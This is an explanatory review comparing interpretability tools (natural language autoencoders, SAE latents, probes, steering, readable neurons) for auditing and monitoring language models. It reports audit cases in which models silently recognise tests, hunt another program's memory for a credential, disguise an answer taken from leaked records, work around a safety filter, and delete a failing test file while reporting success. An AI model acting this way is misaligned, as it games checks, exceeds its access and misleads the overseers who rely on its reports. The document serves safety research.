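In the planted-objective audit, agents with an NLA could find the planted objective without any training data. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read the NLA's explanations along the reply. Some explanations, most often those at the marker that opens the model's reply, described the behaviour as a known reward-model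 bias. The NLA's training text did not mention the Oxford paper.

However, the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the planted model, which had trained on the Oxford documents, so its explanations might have drawn on what it had learned from them as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since a developer could also start from its own model. The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models. A blind auditor wouldn't know which layer to use and might have to train several NLAs.

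Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. The researchers thought an earlier grading guide undervalued evidence from inside the model, so they adapted it to give such evidence more credit. The change is reasonable, but it probably favours the new tool. They adjusted the guide until it matched their own grades on 22 reports, then left it unchanged for all the runs.

Even at a 15% success rate, most audits fail. Ten independent attempts at 12% each would have a 72% chance of at least one success, but in a real audit someone would still have to work out which report was right. NLAs mainly helped agents connect odd habits to their causes, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

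### Test recognition in later models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used NLAs to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the explanation for each one. They counted a transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

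On tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, this method detected 16% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested, though the model never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

The absolute numbers mean little, because the threshold of one explanation in 50 is arbitrary. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count for that reason alone. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, it found recognition of the test less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

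Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Steering the model towards or away from test recognition, using vectors made without an NLA, moved the measured rate in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 sets of tests, although some differences were within the noise. This is better evidence than a handful of striking explanations because the researchers had named the concern beforehand and could predict which way each change should move the result.

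Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) measures test recognition with verbalizer explanations and a probe, rather than the SAE latents used earlier. The probe was built from prompts that did or didn't describe a test. In conversations run by an automated auditor, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some recognition of a test, mostly unspoken. In internal coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the explanations, so the card's examples come from transcripts that both methods flagged. When the researchers turned down contrast vectors for test recognition in an earlier version of the model, it cooperated more often with misuse, but deception and power-seeking hardly increased.

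Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 still reports significant rates of test recognition, which the model does not always put into words. The blogger thezvi had predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later models would get better at telling tests from real use and mention it less.

### Tracing causes in Claude Opus 4.6

Two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 began with odd behaviour that had no known cause. The model's system card lists the practical tools that Anthropic's researchers tried, including SAE latents, an early form of the verbalizer, and *attribution graphs*, which apply attribution to a particular completion.

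Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Verbalizer explanations mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible hint. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned "Russian" before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers counted language mentions in five transcripts, each with a different language, and found almost no references to other foreign languages. They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. This case did not involve SAE latents, but it is the best confirmed in these audits because the faulty data is evidence independent of the explanations.

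Latents did help in the other case, as a check on the explanations. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model used the calculator and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. An attribution graph was consistent with this. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it had more influence on the answer than a latent for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the calculator's output. The result makes a plan to deceive less likely, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the discrepancy.

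### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used latents to monitor for problems during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers listed their concerns in advance, including deception, distress and cheating to get a higher reward. An automated system built contrast sets for these concerns and used them to select latents. The researchers then added latents that had caught their attention in individual transcripts, so they had set most, but not all, of the selection rule in advance.

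They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. This threshold produces many false alarms. If the list contained 20 unrelated latents, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concern. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

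In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched its file system for information on how its work would be scored. In another, the model couldn't finish a web browser task with its tools, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran commands from there. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame fired as it considered emptying them.

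The third case is perhaps the most useful, because developers could fix the broken environment, and rewarding a workaround that the model represents as wrong might encourage others like it. But all of these actions are visible in the transcripts, and the card doesn't compare the latents with a simpler monitor that reads only the text. It is therefore unclear how many of these problems such a monitor would have missed.

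The researchers used latents more freely to investigate destructive or rule-breaking behaviour they had already noticed. In one session, an early version of the model needed a credential to complete a task and searched another program's memory for it. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at several points. Turning it down made the search less common, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also made the search less common, because the model refused the task as unsafe. With other latents of this kind, a moderate increase encouraged the misbehaviour and a larger one suppressed it. An investigator who tested only one strength could easily conclude that such a latent was irrelevant or had the opposite effect.

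Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the action and disapproval of it. As support, the researchers note that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code latent all represent negative emotions, but the highest cosine similarity among the three they list is only 0.13. They also steered the model with many directions to see what makes it take destructive actions in coding sessions. The reliable effects they report came from vectors for emotions and personality traits, such as calm and caution.

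In another session, the model's overly broad database query returned records it was not supposed to read, which contained the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did this, but the model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so its intent was already clear from the text. The latents were more useful for interpreting the original query. No worrying ones were active then, which the researchers took as a sign that the leak was an accident. This is weak evidence, since a dictionary may lack the relevant latent.

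Active latents can also mislead. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a script, the model left a gap where the user could add it. Latents for secrecy and evasion were active, though the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's explanations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents reflected an attempt to get around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who saw only the latents might well have concluded that the model was being deceitful.

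The SAE also missed thoughts about grading, which the researchers were looking for. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success. Verbalizer explanations mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about losing marks for the deletion. SAE latents for knowingly breaking rules were active, but none for grading were. The researchers trust the explanations here because they are so consistent, and suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned a latent for grading. They didn't test whether thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

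They also could not use latents to explain why training had made some of this behaviour more common. The rise in a latent's activation had no clear relation to its effect under steering, and that effect often changed as training went on. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for phrases and commands that the model had used.

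## Comparison with probes, steering vectors and single neurons

An investigator who already knows which concept to look for may not need a sparse autoencoder. With examples of text that does and doesn't contain the concept, they can train a linear probe on the model's activations, or subtract one group's average activation from the other's to get a steering vector. Both are quick to compute, so searching millions of latents is worthwhile only if it gives better results or finds something these methods can't.

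### A one-time cost

Templeton and colleagues argued in 2024 that a dictionary has to be trained only once. It then holds directions for millions of concepts, and a few well-chosen prompts are often enough to find the right one, whereas a probe may need a new dataset for each concept. A dictionary can also contain directions that nobody thought to look for, such as the internal-conflict latent.

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with probes on a few concepts. To get a probe direction for each concept, they took the positive and negative examples they had used to find the latent and subtracted the negative examples' activations from the positive ones'. They couldn't tell what any of these directions represented from the text that activated it most. Most of the directions also failed to steer the model as intended, even where steering with the latent worked. They concluded that probes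 do worse than latents with so few examples, but not that probes are useless in general.

This is to be expected because the difference between two prompts includes everything that distinguishes them, such as length, wording and subject. Suppose the concept adds a vector of length 1 and each prompt adds its own random vector of length 10. With one prompt that contains the concept and one that doesn't, the difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 to the concept's vector. Averaging over 200 prompts of each kind raises this to 0.71, and averaging over 2,000 raises it to 0.95. A latent's direction has already been learned from a huge amount of text, so a few prompts are needed only to identify the right latent.

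New datasets are now cheap to generate. If a language model charges $10 per million tokens, generating 1,000 example prompts of 200 tokens each costs $2 in total. For deception, the hard part is establishing which replies are deceptive. A dictionary doesn't remove this difficulty, because the investigator needs the same information to check a latent.

### Detecting known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. They ran their main tests on Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of up to about 1 million latents, and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

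To build an SAE probe, they recorded the latents' activations on the last token of each prompt, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and fitted a sparse logistic regression to them. They used AUC (also called AUROC) to compare these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

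The researchers measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and scored it on separate test data. If they had chosen SAE probes after seeing the test results, some probe would have won many tasks by luck, because there are so many SAEs and settings to choose from. Having an extra option can also lower the test score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.92 on the validation data and logistic regression 0.91, but on the test data they score 0.88 and 0.90. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower than with logistic regression.

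With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit with so much data, and hoped that latents would help under harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
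| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed test data | New languages, altered names or harder examples, in eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes had a fair chance to help, since the procedure picked them for up to 40 tasks in some of these tests.

In one of the failures, a single latent did not generalize across languages. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", with training prompts in English and test prompts in French. The best latent, whose label described mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. A latent for deceptive emails could have the same gap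 without any sign of it in the label.

These results conflict with work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest activation on any token of the prompt. They did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations, although a single coordinate probably means little. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read:

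score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. Training adjusts q, which sets how much weight each token gets, and v, the pattern the probe detects. SAE probes that use only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the prompt raised this to 19.6% when the baselines still used only the last token, and to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt.

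Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference among the eight designs tested was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite one positive result. On safety-related datasets, Gallifant and colleagues used every latent in the dictionary at once and beat ordinary probes that read only one token.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They hoped that probes built from latents would rely less on accidents of the training data and so generalise better to new kinds of request, including jailbreaks. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on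 similar test data, but were clearly worse than the linear probes on the new kinds of request.

Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. Selecting latents better could not have recovered that information.

After these results, the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. Its findings are not fully independent of those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, worked on both studies.

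Later work has not reversed the result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines scored 0.69 on a test of probing with a few latents, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique" but says that SAE-style maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful work such as lie detection. That is a commentator's summary, not new evidence, but it fits Anthropic's use of a probe and written explanations to measure test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview.

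### Steering towards known concepts

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. Each text is graded from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instructions. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent text about the right concept scores 0 if it ignores the instructions.

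The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. This should have favoured the SAEs. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B. It also includes a later result from Arad and colleagues, who discarded latents that have little effect on the output.

| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
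| A direction trained for steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Latents did about as well as the trained direction on the concepts that passed the filter, but both did much worse than prompting the model. Prompting is less useful for an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves when it stops believing that a situation is a test, because an instruction to stop believing this may itself look like part of a test.

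AxBench also measured detection. The latent with the matching label had an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the difference in average activations. Choosing instead the latent that best separated the labelled examples raised the AUROC to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Poor labels therefore explain most of the gap in detection but not the gap in steering. An investigator with enough labelled examples to pick a good latent can use them to build a slightly better detector without a dictionary.

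Smaller studies have had mixed results. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found that ablating latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) when labelled data was scarce. Farrell and colleagues found that fixing latents at chosen values was worse than the baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. In the controlled tests by Luo and colleagues, simple vectors also did better in Gemma 2 9B.

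### Discovering unknown concepts

Probing and steering tests start with a concept that someone has already named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains most of the negative results. A probe needs labels for its concept, so it can't be used to find a concept that nobody has labelled. Researchers can use a dictionary to find such concepts, for example by listing which properties of a headline predict whether people click on it.

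In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, which mixed texts by people with texts by ChatGPT, a single latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about the writing.

The other dataset, CoLA, is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels, and the sentences often did look ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes differed from a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than either logistic regression or an SAE probe with 128 latents. The wrong labels probably affected the single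 latent less because the researchers used the labels only to choose it, whereas they fitted the other two methods to them.

In both cases, ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same problem. The researchers ran one classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation, and another classifier also flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences. But they only thought to check these baselines after seeing the latents. An investigator could routinely read a classifier's strongest examples, so these cases don't show that a dictionary is necessary, though they do suggest that it makes such problems easier to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a classifier combines every useful cue into one direction, while a dictionary separates the cues and often comes with labels.

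Automatic labels can be misleading here too. The latent that best detected places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label described the names of researchers and scientific authors.

The strongest support for using SAEs to find problems inside a model comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. Nobody would have thought to write a contrast set about villains and sarcasm to explain a model fine-tuned on bad car advice. Arditi and Chen's replication shows more precisely what the SAE added. They began with the difference between two models' average activations, which can be computed without an SAE and might have been enough to suppress the misbehaviour. The nearby SAE latents then suggested what that difference consisted of.

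In that work, however, the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved and had an earlier version to compare it with. In the planted-objective audit, nobody told the auditor what to look for, and an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help. The argument from Peng and colleagues is therefore strongest when something else, such as a second model or a pair of good and bad replies, has already narrowed the search.

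It also helps explain why DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after cutting back its own SAE research. McDougall and colleagues wanted outside researchers to study chat behaviour in larger models, including refusals and jailbreaks. They expected the dictionaries to be useful for debugging strange behaviour. Debugging starts with hypotheses, and researchers can get one even from a latent that fires on only some of the right text. The argument about one-time costs is also stronger for a public collection, because Google has already paid for the training.

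### Readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether dictionaries are necessary to find readable units. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now thinks detects V shapes.

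He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to related ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together.

A neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B can take large positive or large negative values, and each sign is a *pole*. In a preliminary audit of that model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023 but now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

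In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but objects to reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. They describe different models and count different things. For example, a neuron that takes large positive values on legal terms and large negative values on recipes has two unrelated uses, but each of its poles, positive and negative, has only one. The 2023 project scored how accurately written explanations predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new audit judges whether a pole's uses belong together and allows small related offshoots.

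The GPT-2 XL comparison at least uses the same model both times. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, too little to explain the change. But the tools and the definition of success also changed, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend heavily on the threshold, since counting weaker activations makes a neuron look broader. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. He describes the percentages as a rough guide and says their exact values matter less than why things share a neuron.

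IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. He also doubts that reading neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

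### Tests of the neuron claim

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the claim easier for others to test in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what caused the remaining strong activations and how later parts of the model used them. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though they describe some as genuinely polysemantic.

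AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy. The negative examples in this test were random text, so a much too broad description could score well, such as "stop" for a latent that fires only on "can't stop". Overly broad descriptions are less likely to do well on two other tests. When the neurons were ablated, using the descriptions to simulate their strong activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

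Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces an answer. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

A model needs many more neurons to preserve its predictions in general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed blog post, applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The post also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look unusually selective because the model sends each expert a narrow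 range of tokens. It did not test this explanation on Goodfire's model or test the 90% claim.

### Searching neurons instead of latents

If most neurons are readable, an investigator could search them directly without a dictionary. Figures from inneratom-ai imply that Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, compared with 48.8 million latents in one set of Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the model. Neurons also stay the same when someone retrains an SAE, and they introduce no reconstruction error in the MLP layers, whereas a dictionary might lose the relevant information there.

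Far more neurons than SAE latents matter at once. If 100 latents are active in the MLP dictionary at each of the 62 layers, one token has 6,200 active latents, while preserving the model's predictions takes 286,000 neurons. The comparison is rough because the SAEs may distort the predictions by more than 2.9%. Results from Arora and colleagues suggest that attribution could probably cut either set to a few hundred for one particular answer.

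Interpretable neurons also wouldn't make the individual dimensions of the residual stream interpretable. Each layer of Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons writing to a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the directions they write in must overlap. SAEs trained on the residual stream address this overlap, and Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their safety-relevant latents in such SAEs.

Even a clear description of every neuron would not show which ones matter for safety. One neuron that Cammarata describes tracks the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. It would be harmless in a model that summarises product reviews, but it might help cause a sales chatbot to overstate its discounts. Because the description is the same in both cases, the investigator would still need a contrast set, an attribution score or a comparison with an earlier model, all of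 which can be applied to neurons as well as latents.

Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to extract a vague concept such as deception from it, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing. He expects deceptive behaviour to depend on finer parts that nobody can name in advance. His approach would help with the problem of knowing what to search for, but it requires a nearly complete map of the network. He estimates that 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B resist explanation. The same share in Gemma 3 27B would leave between 53,000 and 107,000 unexplained. Even if every pole were explained, Nanda's concern about combinations would remain, since Gemma's 1.3 million neurons form more than 800 billion pairs.

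### Choosing a tool

| Task | Better-supported tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept with labels | A probe on the raw activations for detection. Prompting for steering, or a trained direction where prompting won't work. | SAE probes gave no average gain over 113 tasks (Kantamneni and colleagues). Linear probes generalised better on harmful intent (Smith and colleagues). Prompting had the highest AxBench scores. |
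| Known concept with few examples | A probe for detection. An SAE latent for steering, or for seeing what a direction represents, though the evidence is thin. | SAE probes gave no average gain even with very few examples (Kantamneni and colleagues). Latents were easier to interpret and steer with on a handful of concepts (Templeton and colleagues). |
| Unknown problem | An SAE combined with a second model or with pairs of good and bad replies. Natural language autoencoders when neither is available. | OpenAI found persona latents that nobody had thought to look for. A generic SAE did not reliably help auditors find a planted objective, while natural language autoencoders raised their success rate to between 12% and 15%. Readable neurons have no comparable audit result yet. |
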